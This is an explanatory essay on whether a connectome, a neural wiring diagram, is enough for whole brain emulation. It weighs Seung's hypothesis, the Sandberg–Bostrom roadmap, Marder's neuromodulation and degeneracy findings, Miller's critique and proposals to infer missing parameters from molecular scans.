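# Is the connectome enough? Wiring diagrams and whole brain emulation

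## What a connectome records and what it is said to be enough for

A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses, or junctions, between them. Researchers usually make one by electron microscopy. They fix a brain chemically, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick, photograph each section, and trace every cell from image to image with software and human proofreaders. The first connectome, of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and its 302 neurons, appeared about forty years ago, and the adult fruit fly's followed in 2024. Nobody has yet made one for a mammal. *State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons.

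Some neuroscientists and futurists hope to use such maps for whole brain emulation, which means building a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of detail, and therefore its behaviour. Others doubt that a map of connections could ever be enough for this. They disagree partly about biology and partly because they mean different things by "the map" and "enough".

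### From cells to a matrix

A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals. Its branching dendrites collect input, and its axon, a long thin fibre, carries output to other cells. The signals arise from ion channels, protein pores in the cell membrane that let charged atoms through. A neuron's ion channels and shape, called its intrinsic properties, determine how it responds to input. At most synapses, the sending neuron releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire (excitation) or less likely to fire (inhibition). A neuromodulator, such as dopamine or a neuropeptide, changes how neurons and synapses behave over seconds to hours. It can also drift to cells that have no synapse with the neuron that released it, which is one form of extrasynaptic signalling.

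To represent a connectome in a computer, researchers number the neurons and fill in a square matrix A, where the entry A_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i. Row i lists the inputs to neuron i, and column j lists the outputs of neuron j. In the fly, almost every entry is zero, because only about 0.01% of pairs of neurons make a synaptic contact (Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues, 2024, *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*). The nonzero entries vary widely. *Physical networks as network-of-networks* reports an average of about five synapses between connected neurons, and a maximum of 6,039, in the "hemibrain", a reconstruction of 21,662 neurons from the fly's central brain.

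The table predicts nothing until someone adds a rule for how activity moves through it. Pospisil and colleagues use about the simplest rule there is:

r(t+1) = W r(t)

Here r(t) is a list of every neuron's activity at time t. W is the matrix of synapse counts multiplied by a scaling constant, with positive entries where the sending neuron excites and negative entries where it inhibits. The next activity of neuron i is the sum, over all neurons j, of W_ij times the present activity of j.

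A circuit of two neurons shows that the same matrix A can produce different activity depending on the scaling and the signs. Suppose each neuron makes ten synapses onto the other, each synapse counts for 0.1, and activity is measured as a departure from a resting level. If both neurons excite, a starting state of (1, 1) never changes. If neuron 2 inhibits instead, the same start leads to (−1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and back to (1, 1), so the pair oscillates. If both excite but each synapse counts for 0.09, the activity dies away, and at 0.11 it grows without limit.

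Real connectomes have these gaps. The original worm connectome did not specify which synapses excite and which inhibit. For the fly, software now predicts the neurotransmitter at each synapse from its appearance in the electron microscope, and researchers infer the sign from that. Some models still omit the sign, and *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) uses unsigned counts throughout. The number of synapses is only a proxy for the strength of a connection. Connectomes also omit the time a signal takes to travel down an axon and cross a synapse. They leave out neurons' intrinsic properties too, so two neurons with the same connections look the same even if one fires in bursts and the other fires steadily. In their review *Connectomes*, Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) add gap junctions (electrical contacts between neurons), the capacity of synapses to change, and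 the current state of neuromodulation to the list of omissions. They regard connectomes as necessary but not sufficient for understanding how a nervous system works.

The images behind the matrix also show the shape of each cell and the size of each synapse, and a modeller can use both. But Zanichelli and colleagues point out that electron microscopy captures very little about which receptors sit at a synapse or how ion channels are distributed. These set synaptic strength and excitability.

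### Seung's slogan and his revision of it

The best-known case for the connectome comes from Sebastian Seung, a computational neuroscientist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In his TED talk *I am my connectome*, Seung (2010) had the audience chant the title, then told them, according to Digitalcast's transcript, that it was only a hypothesis. The hypothesis is that memories, and perhaps personality and intellect, lie in the connections between neurons, and nobody yet had the technology to test it. Zuckerman (2010), in *TEDGlobal*, reports that Seung did suggest one test, aimed at companies that freeze the dead in the hope of reviving them, which was to try to recover the connectome of a frozen brain. Seung's reasoning was that if this proves impossible, future doctors might resurrect the body but not the mind.

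Seung's 2012 book, *Connectome*, narrows the claim to a person's stable self. In passages that The Marginalian's *Connectome* reproduces, he compares neural activity to a stream and the connectome to its bed. One self changes from moment to moment with the activity. Another, made up of memories and personality, changes slowly and persists through sleep, and only this self is the "you" of "You are your connectome". The connectome also changes, through what Seung calls the four R's: neurons reweight their connections by strengthening or weakening them, reconnect by making and removing synapses, rewire by growing and retracting branches, and regenerate. If reweighting changes the connectome, then Seung's connectome already includes synaptic strengths, and a table of counts contains less than he has in mind.

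There is decent evidence that the stable self does not depend on continuous brain activity. In some surgeries, doctors cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patient wakes with memory and personality largely intact. *Structural brain preservation* cites these cases and similar recoveries among avalanche survivors. Long-term memory must therefore rest on some lasting structure. This does not show that the structure is the wiring, because ion channels and other proteins are also still there when activity returns. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists for *What are memories made of?*, and 70.5% agreed that connectivity patterns and synaptic strengths primarily maintain long-term memories. The respondents reached no clear consensus on which features or what physical scale is critical.

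In the same book, Seung corrects his slogan to "You are your connectome plus models of neuron types", because a simulation needs both. The chapter was excerpted in Scientific American as *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. Blue Brain, Henry Markram's simulation project in Lausanne, had detailed models of many types of cortical neuron but no cortical connectome, so the project connected its model neurons on the assumption that axons and dendrites connect wherever they collide. Researchers had a connectome for the worm but no good models of its neurons, most of which do not produce the sharp electrical spikes assumed in standard models.

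A neuron type here is a class of neurons with the same electrical and chemical behaviour. Seung compares this to electronics, where engineers assume that all resistors of a kind behave alike and so need only one description of them. Biologists would likewise compile a parts list for the brain, build one model per type, and reuse those models in every normal brain. The wiring-only claim is that the connectome determines what a brain does, without any further biological data. The wiring-plus-models claim is that the connectome is enough once each type of neuron and synapse has a good general model. Seung's considered view is the wiring-plus-models claim, provided that the connectome also labels every neuron by type.

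He concedes that in the worm, the models might hold more information than the map. Its roughly 300 neurons fall into about 100 types, so nearly every neuron differs from all others except its twin on the other side of the body. He also concedes that the original slogan would be "a terrible approximation for a worm", though perhaps nearly perfect for a human. Readers should therefore be cautious about using the worm as a test case, whether the results support the slogan or count against it.

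Seung's other, more serious concession is about neurotransmitter that escapes from a synapse and reaches neurons that the wiring diagram shows as unconnected. If this extrasynaptic signalling turns out to be critical, he accepts that it might be necessary to reject the hypothesis. The remaining claim, "You are your brain", would be safe but of little use to anyone who wants to build a copy, because it could require simulating every atom. Eve Marder, Kenneth Miller and other neuroscientists have raised objections based on neuromodulation and the biology of single cells. In an interview, Scientific American's *The Age of Connectome*, Seung said he did not know whether simulation would be possible, and remarked that having the genome has not given anyone a simulation of a cell.

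### The 2008 roadmap

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), which writers on brain emulation often cite alongside Seung's text, makes a different claim. It is a roadmap that grew out of a May 2007 workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and it begins by distinguishing emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causal dynamics behind them, at some suitable level of description.

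Sandberg and Bostrom define simulation and emulation more strictly in a footnote. Suppose a system's state x changes by a rule f, given inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its outputs are O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates it if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the original if its rule F is also the same as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of states. Since even three neurons can behave chaotically, tiny errors would in time make any copy of a brain diverge from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the model's behaviour is one the original could have shown.

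Zanichelli and colleagues keep this distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would instead find the memory or report that it was missing.

Sandberg and Bostrom then rank levels of success. The lowest are a parts list, a complete scan and a database combining the two, none of which counts as an emulation. A *functional* brain emulation produces basic activity of the right kind, such as sleep and waking states. A *species-generic* one produces the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species. An *individual* emulation resembles one particular brain more than any other and keeps most of its memories and skills. Above these they place emulations that could fill a person's social role, that have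 subjective experience (a *mind* emulation), or that count as a continuation of the original person. They don't examine this top group because they consider its criteria poorly understood and hard to put into practice.

The level of detail that whole brain emulation requires depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, the condition under which a system's larger-scale behaviour can be predicted without simulating its smallest parts. Computers have it, since one can emulate a chip by tracking its bits and ignoring the currents underneath, but turbulent fluids do not. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has such a cut-off somewhere between atoms and gross anatomy, and say that emulation would be infeasible without one. They also assume that brain activity is computable (or that any uncomputable part makes no difference to behaviour), that scientists can understand the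 components well enough to model them without understanding the whole, that a practical computer could run the result, and that a model of the brain and some parts of the body would be enough.

To discuss where the cut-off might lie, they adapt a scale of eleven levels from John Fiala, one of the workshop's participants.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | High-level information processing |
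| 2. Brain region connectivity | Whole regions and the links between them |
| 3. Analog network population model | Neurons or groups of neurons, with activity averaged over time |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Adds firing properties and changing synaptic states |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Adds ion channels, currents, voltages and states of modulation |
| 6. Metabolome | Adds concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
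| 7. Proteome | Adds protein concentrations and gene expression |
| 8. States of protein complexes | Adds how proteins fit together |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Adds the internal geometry of the cell |
| 10. Single molecules | Adds the position of each molecule |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

An informal poll at the workshop found a rough consensus for levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought that levels 8 or 9 might be necessary, at least at first. The poll is nearly twenty years old and covered a small group of invited experts, several of them already committed to the idea, so it is useful as a record of what advocates thought they would need. The rule r(t+1) = W r(t) belongs at about level 3. Level 4 already requires data on how neurons fire, and level 5 requires data on ion channels.

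In a later chapter, Sandberg and Bostrom go further and call modelling all modulatory interactions "probably crucial", because neuromodulation affects mood, consciousness, learning and perception. They report more than 200 known neuromodulators and expect the number to rise. They also discuss chemical signals that spread through the fluid between cells, citing simulations in which dopamine from a single release remains detectable up to 20 micrometres away. So the roadmap does not claim that wiring alone is enough, and evidence that it isn't does not contradict the roadmap.

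### Enough for what, and together with what

"You are your connectome" combines two questions. One is what the connectome should be enough *for*. The wiring of any healthy specimen might be enough to reproduce species-typical behaviour, provided the models are good. Reproducing one individual's memories requires a scan that captures whatever that individual's experience changed, synapse by synapse if necessary. Fiala thought this required at least level 4, while other participants said level 5.

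A conscious mind is harder to emulate, and more data would not obviously help. In the debate *Biostasis* describes, some people think it is enough to capture what each relevant component of the brain computes. Others think the machine's parts would have to interact physically as the parts of a brain do, which might rule out ordinary computers. A perfect connectome with perfect models would not settle this disagreement.

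Whether the connectome is enough also depends on what is supposed to accompany it. This could be nothing, general models of neurons and synapses, or those models plus a record of the brain's chemical state at the time of the scan. Seung's argument is strongest as an account of how people differ. Two laptops of the same make differ mainly in what is on their drives, and in that sense the contents of the drive "are" the laptop, but they still need a processor to run. Similarly, the connectome could hold nearly everything that distinguishes one person from another without being enough to determine what a brain does. Even the account of differences assumes that the same models fit everyone, which is doubtful in some cases. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay, notes that a change of one amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects a person's cognitive style.

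### Counting the bits

Seung supports his slogan with an argument about information. There are far fewer neuron types than neurons, so the models contain much less information than the connectome, and leaving them out of the slogan costs little. He gives no figures. The 2026 essay supplies rough ones for the human brain:

- 170 trillion synapses at 100 bits each make 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits, or about 2 petabytes.
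- 86 billion neurons at 1,000 bits each make 8.6 × 10¹³ bits, or about 11 terabytes.

Describing the synapses takes about 200 times as much data as describing the neurons. This estimate gives each neuron its own parameters, but on Seung's assumption neurons of the same type would share a model, so they would need even less data. With 10,000 types and the same number of bits per model, the models would take ten million bits, just over a megabyte, and labeling every neuron with its type would add about 150 gigabytes. The inputs are guesses, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds for the neurons to need more data than the synapses.

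The sum shows where most of the data lie, but a small part of the data can still be indispensable. An encrypted archive, for example, can run to petabytes and be unreadable without its 256-bit key. A synapse's sign, meaning whether it excites or inhibits its target, also takes little data to record. If every neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits them all, the signs for an entire human brain take one bit per neuron, about five millionths of the total. Yet changing one sign in the two-neuron circuit turned a steady state into an oscillation. Synaptic strength takes little data too. The Kavli Foundation's *Memory Capacity of the Brain is 10 Times More Than Previously Thought* describes work by Bartol, Sejnowski and their team that found about 26 distinguishable sizes of synapse in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. That comes to 4.7 bits per synapse, less than a twentieth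 of the 100.

Properties that take few bits to describe can still be hard to measure. A neuron's ion channels might take only 1,000 bits to describe, but electron microscopy does not show them, so they have to be measured by recording from living cells or staining for particular molecules. The essay distinguishes scanning, which reads out one brain's particular connections, from "functionalization", which means learning the rules by which neurons compute and change. According to the essay, a perfect scan is useless without a functional model, and the main concern is the rules by which synapses change over hours and days. Imaging at synaptic resolution destroys the tissue, so an experimenter sees each synapse only once and cannot watch it change.

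The 100 bits also cover more than wiring. The essay describes them as including a synapse's weight, type and position on the dendrite, as well as the two neurons it joins. Naming two neurons out of 86 billion takes about 73 bits, which leaves about 27 for properties that a bare matrix of counts lacks. The essay therefore compares a richly annotated connectome with the remaining cell parameters. This comparison gives some support to the wiring-plus-models claim, provided the map has annotations that most current maps lack, but it doesn't support the wiring-only claim.

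Theoretical work on network models supports the same conclusion. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical Neural Activities* summarizes this work as showing that a fixed wiring diagram is often compatible with many different patterns of activity, but that recordings from a small subset of the neurons can determine which one is correct. The missing information may well be small, as Seung supposed, but it still has to come from measurements of a living brain.

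## The objection from neuromodulation and the biology of single cells

The best-developed case against reading a brain's function from its wiring comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that moves the stomach of crabs and lobsters. It is much smaller than the worm's nervous system. Eve Marder, a neuroscientist at Brandeis University, has studied it for decades. Physiologists worked out its connections by recording from its cells with electrodes, and they know what the circuit is for. Gutierrez and Grashow (2009), in *Cancer Borealis Stomatogastric Nervous System Dissection*, describe the two parts of the stomach it controls. In the gastric mill, three internal teeth grind food, which the pylorus then filters. The ganglion produces a rhythm for each part. The pyloric rhythm is fast and runs all the time, with three sets of neurons firing in a fixed order. The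 gastric mill rhythm is slower and comes and goes.

The wiring diagram doesn't divide cleanly into a pyloric circuit and a gastric circuit, because the two sets of neurons are heavily interconnected and many cells can fire in time with either rhythm. Which rhythm a cell joins depends on the neuromodulators present. *Dopamine*, a review of that chemical's role in rhythmic movement, reports that dopamine alone affects every aspect of the pyloric circuit, including the ion channels in its neurons and the strength of its synapses.

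### One wiring diagram, many circuits

Marder's argument has three premises:

1. The same connections can support very different activity, depending on how strong the synapses are and which ion channels each cell has.
2. Neuromodulators change both of these throughout the circuit.
3. A wiring diagram does not show which neuromodulators are acting, or which cells respond to them.

If all three hold, wiring alone does not determine what a circuit does. Marder's 2012 review, *Neuromodulation of neuronal circuits*, concludes that the connectome "provides a minimal structure" from which the modulators construct the working circuit. Her *Dynamic Modulation of Neurons and Networks* (1993) had already suggested that functional circuits exist only in the modulatory environment in which they operate.

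Her laboratory demonstrated the first premise with two living cells. The researchers used a dynamic clamp to connect two neurons from the ganglion that normally have no synapse with each other. The clamp is a computer that reads each cell's voltage and injects the current an inhibitory synapse would have produced. The two cells then fired in alternation. Changing either the strength of the artificial synapses or the amount of a single membrane current greatly altered the period of the alternation, although the wiring stayed the same.

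For the second premise, Hamood, Haddad and colleagues (2015), in *Quantitative Reevaluation of the Effects of Short- and Long-Term Removal of Descending…*, cut off the modulatory input to the ganglion in wild-caught crabs. Within 30 minutes the pyloric rhythm slowed and the relative timing of its phases shifted, and the changes lasted. This effect is milder than a neuron switching from one rhythm to the other. Other modulators have stronger effects, such as making a steadily firing neuron fire in bursts or activating a synapse that was anatomically present but silent.

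The third premise follows from how modulators travel. Some reach the ganglion in the blood as hormones. Others are released by neurons whose cell bodies lie in neighbouring ganglia, and these modulators can diffuse well beyond the release site. An electron microscope therefore cannot identify the modulators' targets.

The argument defeats the wiring-only claim but is weaker against the wiring-plus-models claim. Defenders of the latter can reply that a good model of a neuron type would include its response to each modulator, and that a whole-brain emulation would contain the cells that release the modulators. They also don't need to know the exact chemical state at the moment of the scan, since people pass through many such states between sleep and waking and keep their memories. But they do need to know which cells release each modulator and which have receptors for it. That amounts to a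 second map, one of extrasynaptic signalling, which Seung accepted could prove his hypothesis wrong.

Marder calls a connectivity diagram "absolutely necessary" for understanding a circuit's dynamics, but only a starting point. In the early 1980s, as Marder (2015) recalls in *Understanding Brains*, she and Judith Eisen found "to our horror" that nine different circuits among three kinds of pyloric neuron were consistent with their recordings. They settled the matter by killing individual cells with light and seeing what changed. Marder is also sceptical of models that try to copy the brain in full, because each added detail brings its own approximations and unknowns. Someone who wants a working copy might not mind that it is as hard to understand as the original, but the accumulating errors would still matter to them.

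### Different parameters, the same rhythm

The stomatogastric ganglion has also supplied the main evidence for degeneracy, in which different combinations of synapse strengths and intrinsic properties produce the same circuit activity. This is the converse of Marder's argument against wiring, which is that one diagram can produce many patterns of activity, and it has different consequences for emulation.

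The parameters in question appear in the standard equation for a neuron's voltage V, here in simplified form:

C dV/dt = − Σ gᵢ aᵢ (V − Eᵢ) − Σ gₛ s (V − Eₛ)

C is the cell's capacitance. The first sum covers its ion channels. For each kind of channel i, the maximal conductance gᵢ measures how much current the cell's channels of that kind could carry if all were open, aᵢ is the fraction currently open, and Eᵢ is the voltage at which the current changes direction. The second sum does the same for the synapses onto the cell, with maximal conductances gₛ. A wiring diagram shows which gₛ are above zero, and the size of a synapse gives a rough idea of how large its gₛ is, but the diagram contains none of the gᵢ.

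In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Marder tested how much these values matter by simulating 20,250,000 versions of a simplified pyloric circuit with three model neurons (one standing for the pacemaker group) and seven synapses. They used five versions each of two neurons and six of the third, for 150 combinations, and gave each synapse one of five or six strengths, from zero to strong enough to dominate the receiving cell.

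In about 4 million of the circuits, or 20%, the cells fired in the right order. A stricter test, based on recordings from 99 lobsters, required 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, to fall within the natural range. The 452,516 circuits that passed, 2.2% of the total, included all 150 combinations of cells. Across these circuits, six of the seven synapses took every strength tested, from zero to the maximum, while the seventh was almost always weak.

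These results are somewhat encouraging for emulation, because no single set of values is correct and a copy might work without matching every conductance. But nearly 98% of the circuits failed the stricter test, even though all were variations on one small wiring diagram. A conductance value that works in one circuit can fail in another, because its effect depends on the other conductances.

This is a problem for Seung's parts list, which assumes that neurons of a type are interchangeable. The density of a given ion channel in the same identified neuron varies severalfold from one lobster to another. Each animal seems to have its own workable combination of densities. A modeller who paired one animal's synapses with the average channel densities for each neuron type might build a circuit that no animal has, and it might not work.

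*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) examines which of the two sets of parameters a modeller most needs to get right. The study used an updated version of the 2004 model, with nine currents in each of three neurons and seven synapses. An optimisation program found 100 sets of values that all gave a normal pyloric rhythm. The researchers then randomly changed either all 27 intrinsic conductances or all seven synaptic ones, by up to 100% of their starting values, and counted how often the rhythm survived. In all 100 models, the rhythm broke down more readily when the intrinsic conductances changed.

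Part of the difference could come from changing 27 numbers in one case and seven in the other. That is unlikely to explain all of it, because the researchers also varied conductances two at a time in two of the models, and these still tolerated larger errors in the synaptic pairs. The choice of circuit may matter more, since every synapse in the model is inhibitory, and strengthening an inhibitory synapse has less and less effect once it holds the receiving cell near its limit. The researchers accept that synapses might dominate in a mainly excitatory circuit, and they call for a similar study of the cortex or hippocampus. In rhythmic circuits like this one, though, accuracy matters most for the properties that electron microscopy misses.

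Degeneracy also limits what researchers can learn from recording activity. If many sets of conductances produce the same rhythm, the rhythm alone cannot show which set an animal has. Yet the sets respond differently to perturbation. Each model in *Rhythmic circuit function* had its own sensitivities, and a change that one tolerated could silence another. Two emulations that matched an animal equally well at rest could therefore respond differently to a fever, a drug or a new modulator. Sandberg and Bostrom's definition requires an emulation to share the original's internal dynamics, so at most one of them would be a faithful copy.

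Real circuits may be less varied than the models suggest, because an animal's parameters have to work under every condition it normally meets. *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output* (2024) found that several modulators acting together at moderate concentrations make the pyloric rhythms of different crabs more alike. Recordings made across many temperatures and chemical states can expose differences between circuits and help to identify them, because they rule out more candidate models than recordings made under one condition. The precision an emulator needs also depends on the goal. Any working set of parameters might be enough to emulate a generic member of a lobster species, but a copy of one particular lobster would need that animal's own parameters, or a set that produces the same behavior under all relevant conditions.

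### What a dead brain preserves

Kenneth Miller, a theoretical neuroscientist at Columbia University, made a related case about human minds in the New York Times article *Will You Ever Be Able to Upload Your Brain?* (2015). He grants that a civilisation in the very far future could in principle reconstruct a mind from a preserved brain, but he thinks the necessary details are "quite likely far beyond" what any existing method could preserve after death.

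Miller first points out that a connectome might give the average strength of each synapse, but the actual strength changes within milliseconds to tens of seconds as signals arrive, and over minutes to years as the animal learns. The pattern of change differs from synapse to synapse. He compares using a single fixed strength to describing air traffic by the average number of flights between each pair of airports. The molecular machinery that produces these changes contains more than 1,000 kinds of protein. He adds that current theories of memory require each synapse to keep adjusting how easily its strength changes, since otherwise new memories would overwrite old ones or hardly form. A copy with the right strengths but the wrong rules for changing them might remember its past but be unable to learn.

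Miller then extends the point to the rest of the cell. Dendrites respond differently to the same input, depending on their shape and molecular composition, and they too adapt constantly. A "wash of chemicals" from the brainstem alters the state of all these parts as a person falls asleep, wakes or pays attention. Miller suggests that the technology to recreate a mind may be thousands or even millions of years away.

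Miller's timescales are the weakest part of the essay. When he wrote, the best dense reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue he could cite contained 1,700 synapses, and he guessed that a whole human connectome would take centuries. Researchers have since mapped an entire fly brain and a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. The psychologist Gary Marcus objected at the time that Miller had described the brain's complexity but ignored the pace of technology, and he expected uploading within a century or two. But faster mapping does not address Miller's point about synapses, because a larger map of the same kind contains no more information about how each synapse will change.

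The biologist PZ Myers, in Freethought Blogs' *We’ll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation* (2015), replied to Marcus that copying a person would require capturing every molecule in place in an instant. That standard is too strict. Sandberg and Bostrom require only that a model's errors stay below the brain's own noise, and a person who wakes after a night's sleep has not kept every molecule in place either. Myers is more convincing when he points out that the chemical treatment used for electron microscopy destroys information about proteins and ions that a model of a synapse would need.

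The Brain Preservation Foundation, which promotes research into preserving brains after death, answered Miller within weeks. Its *Why Brain Emulation is Coming Sooner Than Many Think* (2015) argues that the brain is noisy and redundant, so it is unlikely to depend on the state of individual molecules. This is plausible, but the brain could still depend on how many molecules of each kind a cell has, and the lobster work suggests that it does. The foundation also points out that detailed simulations already use far more than one fixed strength per synapse, and sees no reason why later ones couldn't include modulators and learning. But Miller had asked where the values for a particular brain would come from.

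The foundation has a stronger reply about preservation itself. Chemicals called aldehydes, pumped through the blood vessels, bind proteins in place and can halt molecular activity within minutes of death. If this works as hoped, much of the detail Miller wants would still be in the tissue, even though a connectome would not include it. The foundation also suggests that someone who mainly wanted to keep their memories might accept "species average" replacements for other features, such as the molecular nets around neurons that may regulate learning. That is a reasonable choice to offer, provided scientists know which features hold the memories.

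### Where memories are stored

The chilled surgical patients mentioned earlier show that memories can survive a pause in the brain's electrical activity. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues add that drugs that block protein production disrupt a memory if an animal receives them around the time of training, but have no effect on recall when given six or more days later. This too suggests that memories depend on a stable structure, though it doesn't show that this structure is the wiring.

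The same paper also reports a result that complicates the case for the wiring. Dendritic spines, the small protrusions where many excitatory synapses sit, disappear from mature hippocampal neurons in the cold and return in the same places on warming. If something similar happens in chilled patients, their memories survive a temporary change in the connectome, and some other structure must record where the spines belong.

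Most specialists still look to synapses to explain memory storage. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) reports that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses, but that conclusive proof is lacking. Neuroscientists also disagree about what storage means. According to The Transmitter's *What makes memories last*, molecular neuroscientists think of it as a set of strengthened synapses, while systems neuroscientists think of computations by whole circuits, in which the cells that represent a memory can change over time.

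The respondents to the 2025 survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues were 33 people who had published on the physical traces of memory and 279 with abstracts at COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. In the survey, 70.5% favoured connectivity and synaptic strengths over "molecular or subcellular details" as the main basis of long-term memory. On whether someone could in theory read a specific memory from a static snapshot of a brain, 45.6% agreed and 32.1% disagreed, even though the snapshot in the question included the brain's biomolecules and so held far more than a connectome.

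Two further questions come close to testing the wiring-plus-models claim. Respondents gave a median 40% chance that a complete structural map of one animal's brain, combined with recordings of every cell type from other members of its species, could yield an emulation with the animal's own long-term memories. The median rose to 62% for recordings from the same animal. So respondents thought it would help to record from the animal while it was alive, which general models of neuron types are meant to make unnecessary.

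These are the opinions of a small share of those invited, as only 12.1% of the memory specialists and 7.3% of the conference group responded. One of the paper's three authors works for the European Biostasis Foundation, a Swiss organisation concerned with preserving people after death. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which makes it less likely that enthusiasts for brain emulation selected themselves. The specialists were, if anything, more doubtful than the conference group that memories could be decoded from a preserved brain, with a median of 30% against 50%, but the sample is so small that this difference could be due to chance.

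### Learning the missing values from molecular scans

If preserved tissue keeps its molecules, a richer scan might supply the values that a connectome lacks. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to obtain them. Its 25 authors include Edward Boyden, a developer of expansion microscopy, which swells tissue so that a light microscope can pick out labelled molecules at very fine scales. They want to train a machine-learning system to estimate, from a scan of this kind, the conductances, time courses and rules of change for each synapse and each part of a neuron. They call it an "ultrastructure-to-dynamics compiler", after the programs that translate code into instructions a computer can run.

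Kording and colleagues think wiring and cell shape are not enough for this purpose. In some cases, the size of a synapse and the types of the cells it joins predict a substantial part of its strength, but synapses that look alike can behave differently, and some may be silent. A synapse's effect on the cell body also depends on the ion channels along the dendrite. Kording and colleagues cite the fly connectome as an example of a superb map that omits key determinants of how neurons fire, combine inputs and change with the animal's state.

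The proposal takes degeneracy into account. Many parameter settings can produce the same recording, so Kording and colleagues would measure the molecules and predict the activity from them, rather than infer the parameters from activity. Because the estimates would be specific to each cell, neurons of the same type would not need to be identical. The method would give a range of values for each parameter, with a measure of uncertainty. A dead brain does not show which modulators were acting, but its receptors could indicate how the parameters would shift when a given modulator arrived.

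To train such a system, researchers need paired data: recordings from a piece of living tissue while they alter it with light, drugs or genetic changes, followed by a molecular scan of the same piece. Kording and colleagues estimate that useful results would require data on hundreds of classes of synapse and many cell types and states, with several kinds of intervention for each. No such dataset exists, and they identify this as the main bottleneck. They see reason for optimism because the recordings need to cover only the components. Once trained, the system could run on any scan, and scanning is quickly getting cheaper. By their rough figures, a dollar bought about a hundred times as much expansion-microscope imaging in 2024 as in 2015, whereas the amount of electrical recording data doubles about every seven years.

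The paper is a research plan and reports no trained system. Its appendix also raises several of Miller's worries. The number of receptors at a synapse is not the same as its strength, and current labels may miss chemical changes to proteins, or those changes may vanish after death. Small errors in millions of parameters might also add up, so the plan is to recalibrate the models against recordings of larger circuits. The paper suggests the method could work for stereotyped circuits but still prove impractical in the mammalian cortex, where cells vary more.

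Kording and colleagues would start with the retina, where an experimenter can control the light going in and record the spikes coming out. Researchers know its roughly 60 cell types well, and Kording and colleagues accept that if the approach fails there, the programme fails. The retina would also test how well the approach handles neuromodulators, since dopamine switches retinal circuits from night to day vision around dawn. Their second proposed test is in the worm, whose wiring researchers have already mapped. There they could measure how much molecular labels improve on predictions from the connectome alone.

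## What simulations of the worm and the fly have shown

Sydney Brenner's group published a nearly complete *C. elegans* connectome in 1986. In a 2012 debate with Seung at Columbia University, Anthony Movshon of New York University used the worm as an argument against mapping larger brains. According to Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate*, he said that nobody had a comprehensive model of how the worm's nervous system produces its behaviour, and that the connectome "by itself has not explained anything". Cornelia Bargmann of the Rockefeller University, who attended the debate and had studied the worm for more than two decades, disagreed. She said that much of what biologists know about the worm's rapid behaviours came through the connectome, and that her group looks at the wiring diagram for every experiment.

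Movshon and Bargmann can both be right, because a map can be a good guide to experiments without being enough to predict their results.

### The worm's wiring and its behaviour

A worm backs away from a touch on the head and moves forward after a touch on the tail. In the 1980s Martin Chalfie, then in Brenner's laboratory, used the wiring diagram to predict which interneurons (cells that link sensory neurons to motor neurons) controlled each response. He then confirmed the predictions by killing those cells with a laser. Chalfie told Scientific American that the connectome was "absolutely critical" to this work.

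The number of synapses, however, is a poor guide to which connections matter. The tail's touch sensor, PLM, makes 31 synapses onto 11 classes of neuron, but the worm needs only one of those classes, PVC, to respond to a touch on the tail. PLM connects to PVC through two gap junctions and two chemical synapses. The touch sensors in the head make 58 synapses, but the essential link is two gap junctions. By 2013, biologists had found this mismatch in every worm circuit they had worked out. A simulation that set the strength of each connection by counting synapses would send most of PLM's signal to cells that the worm does not need for its response to tail touch.

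Some of the worm's wiring also supports opposite behaviours. The sensory neuron ADL promotes avoidance of a pheromone through its chemical synapses and attraction to pheromones through its gap junctions. A neuropeptide receptor can silence the gap-junction route while leaving the other intact. The wiring diagram shows both routes but not which one the worm will use.

Calcium imaging, which uses fluorescent proteins to show when neurons are active, provides more direct evidence. Researchers who used it to measure how activity spreads through the worm's nervous system found that anatomical connections alone do not predict the spread well. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, take this as evidence that extrasynaptic signalling is important. Seung conceded that such evidence would count against his view, though he considers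 the worm a poor guide to the human brain.

### Why nobody has simulated a worm

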